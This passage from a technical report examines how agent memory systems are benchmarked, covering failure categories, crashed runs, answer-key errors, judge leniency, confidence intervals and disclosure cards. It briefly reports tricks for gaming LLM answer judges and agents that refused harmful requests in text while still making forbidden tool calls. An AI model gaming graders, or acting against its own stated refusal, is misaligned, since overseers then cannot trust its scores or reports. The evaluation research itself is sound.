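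Liu and Zhao gave a model from the Qwen3 family the correct passages and a correct list of the claims to check. It still caught only 29% to 56% of unsupported statements, depending on the form in which it checked them. A better search would not have fixed the remaining errors, because the model already had the correct passages.

More evidence did help with a different error, incomplete citations. Memory systems can cite the passages behind each memory, but for almost half of 400 real memories, the cited passages were not enough to support the memory. When Liu and Zhao added other passages from the earlier history, about 60% of these memories were supported. A checker that relied on the citations alone might have thrown those memories away.

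They also changed a single memory in the answering model's context and kept everything else the same. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points across three models. Removing the correct memory raised it by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed that memory. The models could use a correct memory, so the distorted or missing memory caused these failures. The effects are this large because the researchers wrote questions that depend on one memory. These results don't show how often a bad memory causes harm in ordinary use.

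### StreamMemBench: five ways to fail

*StreamMemBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens after a user corrects the agent, which the previous tests don't cover. It uses week-long wearable-camera recordings of six people and covers 7,760 facts about the wearers and the people around them. For each fact, the memory system processes the recordings, as text, up to that point, then gets a task that needs the fact but doesn't mention it. A simulated user confirms or corrects the answer, and the system replies again and saves the exchange. The system then gets a follow-up task that needs the same fact.

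An LLM judge makes up to four pass-or-fail checks: whether the system stored the fact, whether the first answer used it, whether the reply after a correction incorporated the correction, and whether the follow-up answer used the fact. Each run that fails the first task or the follow-up gets one of five labels.

| Failure mode | Stored | First task | After correction | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
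| Formation failure | No | any | any | any |
| Feedback incorporation failure | Yes | Fail | Fail | any |
| Correction consolidation failure | Yes | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Initial evidence use failure | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Evidence-use persistence failure | Yes | Pass | – | Fail |

The rule is easy to apply once the checks are done, but it hides any problem that follows a formation failure. If a system never stored the fact and then ignored the correction, the label records only the storage failure.

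The pass rates below are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The "after correction" column covers only the runs that needed a correction.

| System | Stored | First task | After correction | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search, raw text | 100% | 28.0% | 76.5% | 61.0% |
| Plain search, extracted facts | 71.5% | 30.9% | 65.2% | 41.1% |
| Mem0 | 60.7% | 35.0% | 72.3% | 41.0% |
| EverMemOS | 44.9% | 35.0% | 76.9% | 48.9% |
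| A-Mem | 100% | 34.9% | 84.6% | 65.0% |
| MemOS | 68.0% | 2.9% | 77.3% | 4.0% |
| MemoryOS | 100% | 23.9% | 80.2% | 62.0% |
| MemSkill | 52.6% | 18.9% | 74.1% | 36.0% |

A-Mem, MemoryOS and plain search over raw text keep the original text, so they always pass the storage check and have no formation failures. Systems that extract facts have more formation failures. But storing everything didn't lead to better first answers. A-Mem stored every fact and Mem0 stored 61% of them, yet both used the fact in about 35% of first tasks.

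MemOS usually takes in a correction and then fails the follow-up, so most of its failures are labelled correction consolidation failures. Liu and colleagues read some of these cases and found facts that were in the store but that the search had not returned, although the label suggests that MemOS forgets what the user told it. Their automatic checks use the store and the answers but not the search results, so the labels don't distinguish facts that were stored but not retrieved from facts that were retrieved but not used.

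The MemOS pass rates of 2.9% on first tasks and 4.0% on follow-ups also need re-examining. In a separate check on 100 cases, with the same model and the same limit of ten retrieved items, MemOS passed 22% of first tasks and 27% of follow-ups. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large.

A smaller experiment shows more directly that saving a correction helps. Liu and colleagues ran the same follow-up task with and without the earlier exchange in memory. Among the 123 cases where the user had corrected the first answer, saving the exchange raised success from 19.5% to 35.0%, though nearly two thirds of the follow-ups still failed.

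### Refusals, crashes and vanished queries

A report should count correct refusals, mistaken refusals and wrong answers separately, because refusals and wrong answers have different consequences. If an assistant says it doesn't know how much the user's dog Biscuit eats, the user can ring the vet, but if it confidently says 200 grams when the right amount is less, the dog gets too much food. Refusing is also sometimes the right response, as it is for some questions in LongMemEval.

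A report should also include the answer prompt, because some prompts discourage refusals. Zhu and colleagues found that, as similar facts built up in plain search over raw text, GPT-4o mini rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. Their prompt asked for only a value, which they say made declining less likely. Models also differ in how often they decline. When Liu and Zhao gave Llama 3.3 70B a distorted memory and asked for the original fact, it declined about half the time.

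Crashed runs are a bigger problem for the score, because they may have no answer to mark. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, the August 2026 study that compared four ways of giving an agent memory, found that some queries in the MemoryArena benchmark's set of linked web-research questions disappeared from the results instead of scoring zero. When the agent returned no answer, the benchmark's code sent the judge the entire record of the run, about nine megabytes. That was too long for the judge, which returned an error, so the query was dropped.

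The benchmark's scoring method also skips unanswered parts of a query. The study recalculated the scores on 20 queries, split into 142 parts, counting every unanswered part as wrong.

| System | Parts answered | Score, answered parts only | Score, all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLake | 133 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Plain search | 92 | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| Full history | 134 | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Mem0, original run | 32 | 3.3% | 1.9% |
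| Mem0, shortened text | 120 | 10.7% | 8.9% |

Plain search scores higher than MemoryLake if unanswered parts are ignored, but lower if they are counted as wrong. Counting them as wrong favors MemoryLake, with which all the study's authors are affiliated, but it is also fairer, because a user who gets no answer has not been helped. The study used only 20 queries, so neither ranking is reliable.

Mem0 appears twice because its service rejects any text above 100,000 tokens, and the agent's logs reached 216,751. The rejected logs caused errors, and the harness skipped those queries after three retries. Mem0 therefore never reached the final question of any query and scored 0 out of 20 on final questions. When the researchers shortened each log before saving it, Mem0 scored 3 out of 20. The zero reflects the service's size limit, not how well Mem0 remembers. The second score isn't directly comparable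 with other systems' scores either, because only Mem0 received shortened text. The study rightly publishes both runs.

Retries can change a score just as much. In a separate test of MemoryLake alone on all 221 queries, the researchers reran only the parts that had no answer and kept any new answers, so a retry could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Success on the final question rose from 37 queries to 59, or from 16.7% to 26.7%. A reader who saw only the 26.7% would not know that ten points came from retries.

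Some experiments can reasonably leave out broken runs. Liu and Zhao excluded malformed replies when they measured the effect of changing one memory, because such a reply gives little evidence about the memory. When their search hit its limit, they recorded "unresolved" as a separate result instead of treating the memory as unsupported. But a crash counts as a failure in a system's overall score. A report should give the number of runs started, answered, refused, crashed and stopped by a limit, and calculate the main score over all the runs started.

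### A coarse split or a fine one?

A coarse split between over-budget failures and wrong answers within budget is easy to compute and hard to dispute. The over-budget share requires only a count of memory calls, and the share wrong within budget also requires the verdicts already needed for any accuracy score. But the split doesn't show which part of the system to repair.

Finer failure categories make it clearer what to fix, but they require more judgements, each of which can be wrong. In *StreamMemBench*, human annotators agreed with the automatic verdict in 92% to 96% of cases on each of four checks. If the disagreements were independent, about 23% of runs with all four checks would have at least one disputed verdict. Not every dispute would change the label, but differences of a few percentage points between failure categories mean little.

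Some failures don't fit a single category. *EdgeMem* (2026), which traced errors in several memory systems, found that one failure often involves several faults, because a later step treats an earlier mistake as fact. It also found that MemGAS's released code never passes the retrieved evidence to the step that writes the answer. A classifier would probably label those errors "retrieved but not used", so a developer might spend weeks revising the prompt when the fault is in the code.

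Other failures fit none of the four categories. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined programming tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. The researchers read the runs that failed with memory and found 115 cases where the memory had visibly misled the agent, for example when the agent applied an old fix from memory to the wrong component. In these cases the system had stored and retrieved the memory, and the failure came from using it. The researchers sorted the cases into four types of their own. A case can belong to more than one type, so the counts can add up to more than 115.

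The coarse split should therefore cover every run, but the finer categories can come from reading a random sample of failures. The report should state who or what assigned the labels and whether they can overlap. For MemOS-Tree with Qwen3-32B, reading 50 of the 466 wrong answers would estimate each category's share to within about 14 percentage points, enough to show whether most of the errors come from the search or from the model.

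## Which checks show whether a score is stable?

In *FlexA-Mem*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the same set-up twice on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in nine apps, and got scores 4.8 points apart. In one of their comparisons, their memory system leads its closest rival by 2.4 points, so a rerun could erase or reverse the lead.

Besides chance, changes to the answer key, judge, prompts, backbone or harness can move a score while the memory system stays the same. Several of these changes have moved scores by far more than five points.

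### Errors in the answer key

penfieldlabs found 99 errors in LoCoMo's answer key. In one, the key gives the answer as "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker says only "this beauty" and the image caption describes a red sports car. The name comes from a search string for stock photos, which no memory system receives. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) say in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* that they independently found many of the same errors. They sell a memory system, and Penfield says it works on one too, but anyone can check the errors against the conversations. Petrov and colleagues also object to questions that the conversation never answers. One asks about John's financial status, and the reference answer is "Middle-class or wealthy". The only evidence is John's remark that his kids "have so much and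 others don't", so a system could store that remark perfectly and still fail the question.

According to penfieldlabs, a perfect system would score about 93.6% on LoCoMo, but this is true only if the judge follows the answer key strictly. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a charity race that took place "last Saturday", for which the key says Sunday. A model answered Saturday. Two human markers followed the key and marked it wrong, but an LLM judge that also saw the conversation marked it right. Zep's claimed 94.7% is above the supposed maximum, which could mean that its judge was lenient or its system sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the key.

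penfieldlabs calls the 6.4% error rate a "noise floor" that makes small differences between systems impossible to interpret. But an error rate in the key is not a margin of error for a comparison, because both systems face the same faulty questions. The measured lead is a weighted average:

Measured lead = (1,441 × lead on sound questions + 99 × lead on faulty questions) ÷ 1,540

If two systems do equally well on the 99 faulty questions, a true lead of 5 points shrinks to 4.7 and the ranking stays the same. If one system matched the key on all 99 and the other on none, the errors would add 6.4 points to the first system's lead. A more realistic danger is that the errors favour one kind of system. For example, a system that confuses the two speakers could gain up to 1.6 points on the 24 questions where the key names the wrong speaker.

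A card should therefore name the version of the key and give the lead both with and without the known faulty questions.

### What the judge lets through

penfieldlabs also tested the judge. For each of the 1,540 questions, it generated an answer that was on the right topic but deliberately wrong. It then gave these answers to GPT-4o mini, with the judging instructions that published evaluations use. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but let through nearly two thirds of vague answers that identified the topic and missed every detail.

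The effect on a published score depends on how a system goes wrong. Let a be the share of answers that are really right, s the share of right answers the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts:

Published score = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Suppose the judge accepts every right answer, and two invented systems make different kinds of mistakes.

| System | Really right | Wrong answers accepted | Published score |
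|---|---|---|---|
| A, makes specific errors | 70% | 11% | 73.3% |
| B, gives vague answers | 65% | 62.8% | 87.0% |

System B is worse but leads by almost 14 points. If both systems gave vague answers when they were wrong, A would still lead, but by 1.9 points instead of 5. A lenient judge can therefore reverse a lead when the systems make different kinds of mistakes, but only shrinks it when they make the same kinds. So penfieldlabs goes too far in saying that score differences below 63 points mean nothing with such a judge.

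Other evidence suggests that LLM judges are not always this easy to fool. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tested three tricks: padding answers with extra text, giving several possible answers when the model was unsure, and following a right answer with a contradiction. According to a summary of the paper, none of these tricks raised scores and many lowered them. The difference may come from the judge's instructions, since Mem0's instructions tell the judge to accept an answer that touches on the same topic as the reference. The 62.81% comes from answers designed to be wrong, so it doesn't measure how often real systems give vague answers.

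The audit tested only whether the judge accepts wrong answers, but a judge can also reject right ones. A team can test its own judge for both faults with a hundred or so answers, and could then write on the card: "Judge accepted 6 of 50 vague wrong answers and 2 of 50 specific wrong answers, and rejected 1 of 50 right answers."

### Changing the judge or its instructions

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score six memory systems on LoCoMo under three sets of instructions, each from the developers of a different system. The top-ranked system changed depending on which instructions were used.

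| Instructions from | MAGMA | Nemori | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGMA | 67.0% | 60.2% | MAGMA, by 6.8 points |
| Nemori | 74.1% | 78.1% | Nemori, by 4.0 points |
| SimpleMem | 66.5% | 64.9% | MAGMA, by 1.6 points |

MAGMA and Nemori each rank first under their own developers' instructions. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom also built MAGMA, conclude that the ranking is robust. The other four systems do keep the same places throughout, but first place, which vendors advertise, changes with the instructions.

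Replacing the judge model can matter less. Li and colleagues graded six Qwen models' answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Scores changed by 0.7 to 3.3 points, and the models' ranking stayed the same. But the leader's score fell while the other five scores rose, so its lead shrank from 3.8 points to 2.4. Xu and colleagues also used two judges, which agreed on 96.2% to 99.0% of LongMemEval answers, depending on the method and budget. On 500 questions, 96.2% agreement leaves 19 disputed answers, which could change a score by up to 3.8 points.

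These checks take little extra work because a team can mark saved answers again without rerunning the agent. If switching between two reasonable judges or sets of instructions changes which system is ahead, the card should give both results.

### The answer prompt and the question type

LoCoMo's original metric, F1, depends heavily on answer length. In an example from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, the reference answer is "Sweden". The reply "Sweden" scores 1.00, but "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40 because only one of its four words matches (precision 0.25, recall 1).

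The paper then gave GPT-4o mini the full history and changed only the answer prompt.

| Answer prompt | LoCoMo F1 |
|---|---|
| From the SimpleMem paper | 18.7% |
| From the LoCoMo paper | 36.1% |
| Asks for a terse answer | 52.9% |

The paper attributes the 34-point range entirely to answer length. An LLM judge would probably accept both replies about Sweden, so the prompt should affect judged scores less than F1. The experiment reports only F1 for the three prompts, so it doesn't show how much less.

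A prompt can also reveal the question type. Li and colleagues compared LoCoMo-style prompts that disclose it with prompts that present each question as a normal part of the conversation. Disclosure raised scores disproportionately on questions about dates and on adversarial questions. The adversarial gain makes sense, because a model told that a question may be a trick is more likely to decline to answer. A user asking about Biscuit's food wouldn't announce that the ration had changed. A card needs the full answer prompt and a line such as "question type not disclosed to the agent".

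### Another backbone

According to *Harness the Memory*, 81% of memory systems use a GPT model as their main backbone, so their published results give little evidence of how they work with other models. Xu and colleagues tested FlexA-Mem with three models. FlexA-Mem gives the agent a short timeline of everything it has done, then fills the remaining space with details from the original text. Observation masking, a simpler method, hides old tool results. Both methods had a 4,000-token limit on AppWorld.

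| Agent's model | FlexA-Mem | Observation masking | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.3% | 35.7% | 28.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.3% | 58.3% | 9.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 87.5% | 6.5 points |

GPT-5.4 mini wrote FlexA-Mem's timeline in every case, so only the model using the memory changed. FlexA-Mem wins with all three models, but a reader who saw only the first row would greatly overestimate its advantage with Gemini.

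A different backbone can also reverse a ranking. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality*, SimpleMem beats MemRL on LoCoMo by 56.5% to 47.5% with Qwen3-32B, but MemRL wins by 62.0% to 46.0% with Qwen3-4B. Each score covers only 200 questions, but the gap between the systems shifts by 25 points, which is too much to attribute to chance. The two models differ in how they answer as well as in size. The smaller one answers directly while the larger one reasons first, which may be why MemRL did better with the smaller model.

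The backbone model often writes the memory as well as reads it. When Jiang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, Nemori's score fell from 78.1% to 44.7%, and the share of memory operations with badly formatted output rose from 17.9% to 30.4%. They describe this as a silent failure that corrupts the memory, but they counted errors that the software could recover from, so formatting errors may explain little of the drop in score. A card should name both the model that writes the memory and the model that answers, even if they are the same.

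### Is the benchmark too easy for the backbone?

A benchmark is saturated, in Jiang and colleagues' sense, when a model can do well by reading the whole history, without any memory system. Their measure of this, the Context Saturation Gap, is the difference between two of the evidence conditions:

Δ = score with the memory system − score with the full history in context

If the backbone and the test procedure stay the same, a value near zero or below means the benchmark gives no evidence that memory improves accuracy.

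The gap depends on the model as well as the dataset. penfieldlabs cites results from Mastra, another developer, in which GPT-4o scored 60.20% on LongMemEval-S with the full history and 84.23% with Mastra's memory, so Δ is +24 points. In Xu and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, GPT-5.4 mini scored 88.4% with the full history and 88.6% with the best memory system, so Δ is only +0.2 points. The two studies used different memory systems and procedures, but the newer model's ability to read long histories probably explains most of the difference. On LoCoMo, the best memory system in Xu and colleagues' study scored 5.3 points below the full history.

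A developer could therefore make almost any memory system look valuable by choosing an old backbone model. Every results table should include a full-context baseline run on the same model, rather than one taken from an older paper.

### The harness and its tools

*HEAMS* (2026), a framework for testing memory systems, distinguishes two strategies for using an agent's memory. In the "tool-use" strategy, the model decides when to search, while in the "deterministic" one, the harness searches before every turn and adds the results to the model's context.

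The choice can determine whether the agent uses its memory at all. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) gave coding agents a memory store that already contained useful facts, but the agents almost never opened it voluntarily. When the harness inserted entries from the same store at the right moment, the entries reached the agents every time. The evaluation was small and does not show that the agents solved more tasks. Still, a tester who relied on the tool-use strategy could easily have blamed the store.

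The available tools also affect what an agent stores. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that keep their memory as a folder of text files. Changing the tools affected how the folder was organised as much as changing the model did. Better organisation roughly halved the resources needed to search large stores, but it did not improve any agent's answers. Changing the tools can therefore change a system's resource use without changing its accuracy.

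Larger gains are harder to attribute. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality*, a harness that searches raw text scores 45.0% on LoCoMo with Qwen3-32B. The paper's own harness scores 67.3% with the same model, but it adds both a pre-built index and a check on whether the agent has found enough evidence. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, warns that gains like this may come from more convenient tools instead of better memory.

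*InfoOrgBench* (2026) separates the effect of the model from the effect of the harness by running nine models in each of five harnesses. Those 45 combinations are too many for most teams, but testing two memory systems in two harnesses takes only four sets of runs and would show whether the harness changes which system scores higher. The card entry could read: "Memory search offered as a tool, model decides when to call it, limit of six steps, no internet access."

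Internet access belongs in that entry because an agent could find answers online instead of in its memory. When Xu and colleagues cut off the internet on 95 software issues, FlexA-Mem's success rate fell by 4 to 5 points. But two ordinary runs on those issues differed by 5.3 points, so the fall could be due to chance.

### Uncertainty over questions

Suppose a system answers 350 of 500 questions correctly, or 70%. If the questions are a random sample of those that users might ask, another 500 would give a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation:

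Standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so the interval around this 70% score runs from 66.0% to 74.0%. The interval widens with fewer questions. LoCoMo's smallest ordinary group has only 96, so a score of 70% on that group has an interval of about 9 points either way. Penfield's *Proposal* reports that chance could explain the difference in 56% of comparisons between systems on individual LoCoMo groups. In those comparisons, the groups are too small to show whether one system is better.

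Now suppose a second system scores 73% on the same 500 questions. The two intervals overlap considerably, but overlap is a poor test when both systems answered the same questions. A paired comparison uses the questions on which their results differ. The table gives two invented cases in which System A scores 73% and System B scores 70%.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 340 | 290 |
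| Only A right | 25 | 75 |
| Only B right | 10 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 125 | 75 |
| 95% interval for A's lead | 0.7 to 5.3 points | −1.5 to 7.5 points |

If x is the number of questions only A got right and y the number only B got right, the standard error of A's lead on n questions is:

√(x + y − (x − y)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Xu and colleagues use the exact McNemar test, which counts only the questions that exactly one system got right. It gives the probability that fair coin tosses would split those questions at least as unevenly. If A alone got 25 right and B alone got 10, the probability is about 1.7%, so A is probably better. For 75 against 60 it is about 23%, so the lead could easily be chance. A leads by 15 questions in both cases, so a reader can't tell them apart from the two scores alone. A card should therefore give the number of questions that both systems, only A, only B and neither got right.

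These calculations treat every question as independent, which is wrong for LoCoMo. Its 1,540 questions come from ten conversations, and one badly stored conversation can affect about 154 answers. Under that assumption, a score of 70% has an interval of 2.3 points either way. If results within a conversation had a correlation of just 0.01 (an invented figure), the interval would grow to 3.6 points. Xu and colleagues allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole conversations instead of single questions, but ten conversations are still very few, however many questions each has.

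### Uncertainty over repeated runs

An agent can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Repeating a run shows how much the score varies on the same questions, but not how much it would change with different ones. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality* reports a noise figure of 1.4 points for LoCoMo, which appears to describe variation between runs. With only 200 questions, the confidence interval for its best score is about 6.5 points either way, and more runs would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions. The paper's harness leads the next-best system by only 0.8 points, which is less than either figure.

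Even with only one run, the usual interval includes some luck in individual answers, but not effects on a whole run, such as a change to a hosted model or a memory service that hasn't finished indexing. Only repeated runs can reveal those effects, and the team has to rebuild the memory for each one. Petrov and colleagues also turn off caching, because a harness that reuses saved model replies can make a system look more consistent than it is.

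An average may not show how reliable a system is for one user. Microsoft's *An open-source benchmark that measures what memory does for AI agents* reports pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five runs. Two agents that both average 80% can differ widely on this measure. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task in any run would have a pass^5 of about 33%. A predictable agent, which always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, would have a pass^5 of 80%.

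In *FlexA-Mem*, the 2.4-point lead over ReadAgent, another memory method, is four of the 168 tasks in AppWorld's standard set, while the 4.8-point difference between two runs is about eight. With a larger token budget, FlexA-Mem leads by 6.0 points, or ten tasks. Xu and colleagues say that both leads fall within the 4.8-point variation, but the 6.0-point lead exceeds it. Still, neither lead is statistically significant, and their appendix reports two runs of a reduced version of FlexA-Mem that differ by 7.1 points. In a second run with the larger budget, FlexA-Mem scored 74.4% instead of 78.0%, which would cut the 6.0-point lead to 2.4 points.

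The evidence is much stronger on a harder set of 417 tasks, where FlexA-Mem leads ReadAgent by 11.5 points with the smaller budget. Xu and colleagues also tested FlexA-Mem on 147 tasks they had not used before. They fixed the code and five predictions in advance, so they could not choose a favourable comparison afterwards. Three predictions held, including that FlexA-Mem would beat the strongest rival in that test, which it did by 12.2 points. The other two predicted leads were too small to rule out chance. Because most set-ups ran only once, this test supports FlexA-Mem better than the small leads in the main results do.

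A card should state the number of complete runs, each run's score and whether the team rebuilt the memory between runs. The 4.8-point difference comes from one pair of runs, and other pairs differed by more, so it should not serve as a general margin of error.

### What to check first

A team that can't afford every check could work through them in this order. The first three need no new agent runs.

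1. Save every answer and its mark, then calculate the confidence interval and the four paired counts.
2. Read the questions on which the two leading systems got different marks. In Case 1 above, there are only 35. This finds errors in the key or the judging that create a lead, though not errors that hide one.
3. Test the judge on vague wrong answers, then mark the saved answers again with stricter instructions.
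4. Run the full-context baseline with the same backbone and answer prompt.
5. Repeat the closest comparison at least three times, rebuilding the memory each time.
6. Repeat it with a second backbone, and then in a second harness.

The claim should determine which check comes first. A company that advertises a memory system as working with any model needs to test it with a second backbone before paying for a third run with the first.

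## Is a written card enough, or must the run records be published?

Readers can learn from a written card how a team ran its test, but to check the grading or work out the score under a different scoring rule, they need the saved answers and sometimes the full log of each run. Most evaluations now come with neither a complete card nor the records.

### What benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs for agents to fix. The researchers spent an afternoon with the reports and the benchmark's code and still didn't know which score to cite. The scores came from different harnesses, and the maintainers had since retagged the official harness, so even its version was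 hard to recover.

Their May 2026 audit covers twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight on agents and four on older static tests such as school maths questions. An auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five fields and averaged the scores.

| Field | What the auditor looked for | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
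| Harness | Software version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, environment | 0.44 | – |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Named categories with counts | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The auditor looked for the tokens, money or time used to run the models, and none of the eight agent papers reported any of these. AgentBench came closest, with approximate numbers of model calls. Even a count of calls would be useful in a memory test, since Shao and colleagues state their whole retrieval budget that way.

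A single auditor scored everything in one pass, and some scores are hard to reconcile. AgentBench got full marks for inference settings because it states its sampling method and makes one attempt per task. The SWE-bench paper also states both, but got half marks because it omits the inference engine, which AgentBench omits too. MBPP, a static coding test, got full marks on cost for reporting the cost of training, while SWE-bench got no marks for reporting the same kind of information. Correcting these scores would narrow the gap between 0.38 and 0.66 but not close it.

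Agent papers score higher on the harness field, which static tests don't need, than they do on average, and their mean would fall to 0.36 without it. This contradicts Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that the field lowers the agent mean.

A bigger limitation is that all twelve papers introduce benchmarks, none of which is about agent memory. The audit therefore can't show how much a company discloses when it announces a score for a new memory system. Every zero in the audit came from an omission rather than a false statement, so Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi have more confidence in software that writes the disclosures automatically than in stricter peer review.

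### What evaluation code leaves out

A team can report its failed runs only if its software counts them. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) inspected the code of 50 popular repositories for testing or training agents, each at a fixed version. None showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score.

In 11 cases the code silently let such failures change the headline score. In 31 it dropped them or mixed them with ordinary results without a visible count, and in nine it logged them somewhere less prominent. (One repository appears twice because two of its tests behave differently.)

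That repository is simple-evals, and the worse of its two tests is SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. If the software can't read the judge's verdict on an answer, it records the question as "not attempted", and the accuracy figure covers only attempted questions. In a made-up run with 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 unreadable verdicts, the score would be 67% instead of 60%.

Not all 50 repositories hide their failures. HELM, a large evaluation suite, keeps enough detail in its full output for a reader to recover the number of failures, and Inspect AI reports errors on individual samples by default. Masters and colleagues also chose the repositories by category, not at random, and did not include the code for LoCoMo or LongMemEval. Still, the queries missing from the MemoryLake study's results show that memory benchmarks can have the same fault.

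### What the laboratories state

The leading laboratories publish more about their settings than the benchmark papers do. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the card gives a context size of 1 million tokens, maximum reasoning effort and five trials for some results, and separates single-agent scores from multi-agent ones. Another summary, by Agentpedia, lists long-context scores at both 256,000 and 1 million tokens.

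Even a document of that length can contain a wrong setting. The card's changelog corrects the effort level originally stated for one result. Readers with only the written statement could hardly have found the error.

Context size no longer describes everything an agent can remember. Long sessions have usually relied on compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work when the context window fills up. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a new way for Codex, its coding agent, to preserve and retrieve earlier work. Two agents with the same window can therefore keep very different amounts of a long history. Reports of long-context or agent results should state whether compaction was on, when it started and whether the agent could retrieve the original text.

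The setting name "maximum effort" doesn't tell a reader how much text the model produced, so it isn't a token budget either. Outside testers already report that amount. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page on Anthropic's November 2026 model, lists 275 million output tokens, 44.1 minutes per task and $26.54 per task beside the model's index score of 65. An academic group that runs its own tests could report the same figures from its bills and logs.

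### A short card written by the software

The best argument for a written card is that people will read it. The eight fields proposed by Shao and colleagues fit on half a page, while readers need software to make sense of a full log of 2,000 runs. For a closed product or a test on private conversations, a card may also be the only thing a company can release.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi want the harness to produce the card. At the end of a run, it writes a small file with the benchmark version, the number of questions, the tools, the step limit, the model, the date, the tokens used and the number of failures of each kind. They wrote demonstration patches of about 30 lines each for two open-source agent tools. Once a team has such a patch working, each further card takes almost no extra work.

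The file identifies the test environment by a digest, a code computed from the environment's files. Any change to the software changes the digest, whereas a label such as "latest" may point to different software next month. None of the eight agent papers in the audit gave a digest. Leaderboard operators could ask for the file with every submission and display which fields are complete, without running any models.

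Box-ticking is a danger here. Their validator checks only that the temperature, a sampling setting normally around 0 to 1, is a number, so it would accept 999. Taking the values from the run itself prevents many slips, but it doesn't flag a bad set-up. When Mem0's researchers tested Zep in 2025, an automatic card would have shown that both speakers had the role of "user", but someone who knew Zep would still have had to recognise that as a problem.

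A card also includes only the metrics its designers thought to include. If it gives Pass@2 and P90R, a reader who needs Pass@3 cannot calculate it.

### What a rollout card contains

A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. Masters and colleagues propose that teams publish their rollout records and an exact account of how they computed the score from them. The Biscuit question shows what the records and the account would contain.

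| Part | Contents | For one run of the Biscuit question |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout record | Task, environment, actions, tool results, timing, status and errors | The query "Biscuit food", the February conversation it returned, the answer "200 grams" |
| View | The fields that one analysis reads | The agent's answer and the reference answer |
| Reporting rule | The procedure that turns those fields into a score | The judge and its instructions, and how crashed runs count |
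| Drops manifest | What the analysis left out | Search results, number of searches, any excluded runs |
| Release information | Redactions, access limits and licences | Full record, because Biscuit's owner is invented |

The same record can support several views. An accuracy score requires only the answers, while Pass@B also requires the number of memory calls. Readers who see only the accuracy score can learn from the drops manifest that the call counts exist and where to find them.

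The proposed file format keeps append-only logs of events and changes, so a correction appears as a new entry and the old one stays. That would suit memory systems, which often overwrite facts. An outsider needs the history of the store as well as the final answer to tell whether a system never stored Biscuit's new ration or stored it and later altered it.

Masters and colleagues tested the idea on results that other researchers had released. One dataset, GAP, covers agents that receive harmful requests. Of 4,855 written responses marked safe, 1,002 came with a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those cases the agent had visibly refused the request. They present this as a finding missing from the original paper, but that is doubtful because the paper's subtitle is "Text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety in LLM agents".

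Their second dataset, MAESTRO, is a better example. It records teams of agents working together, which are usually reported only as succeeding or failing. In the logs, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run used 11,586, a difference nobody could have investigated from the success rate alone. The extra work may not have caused the failures, since harder tasks probably need more work and also fail more often.

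### Missing patches on SWE-bench

The clearest example of a reporting rule at work requires only division. Masters and colleagues compared two published sets of results on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, where an agent reads a bug report and submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). Both used the same version of GPT-4o, one with the SWE-agent software and the other with Agentless.

SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 problems, and Agentless submitted none for 4. One scoring rule counts each missing patch as a failure and divides the number of solved problems by 500. The other divides it by the number of patches submitted, which is 450 for SWE-agent and 496 for Agentless. The paper gives only the resulting gaps, but both match 116 solved problems for SWE-agent and 194 for Agentless.

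| Rule | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing patches count as failures | 116 ÷ 500 = 23.2% | 194 ÷ 500 = 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Only submitted patches count | 116 ÷ 450 = 25.8% | 194 ÷ 496 = 39.1% | 13.3 points |

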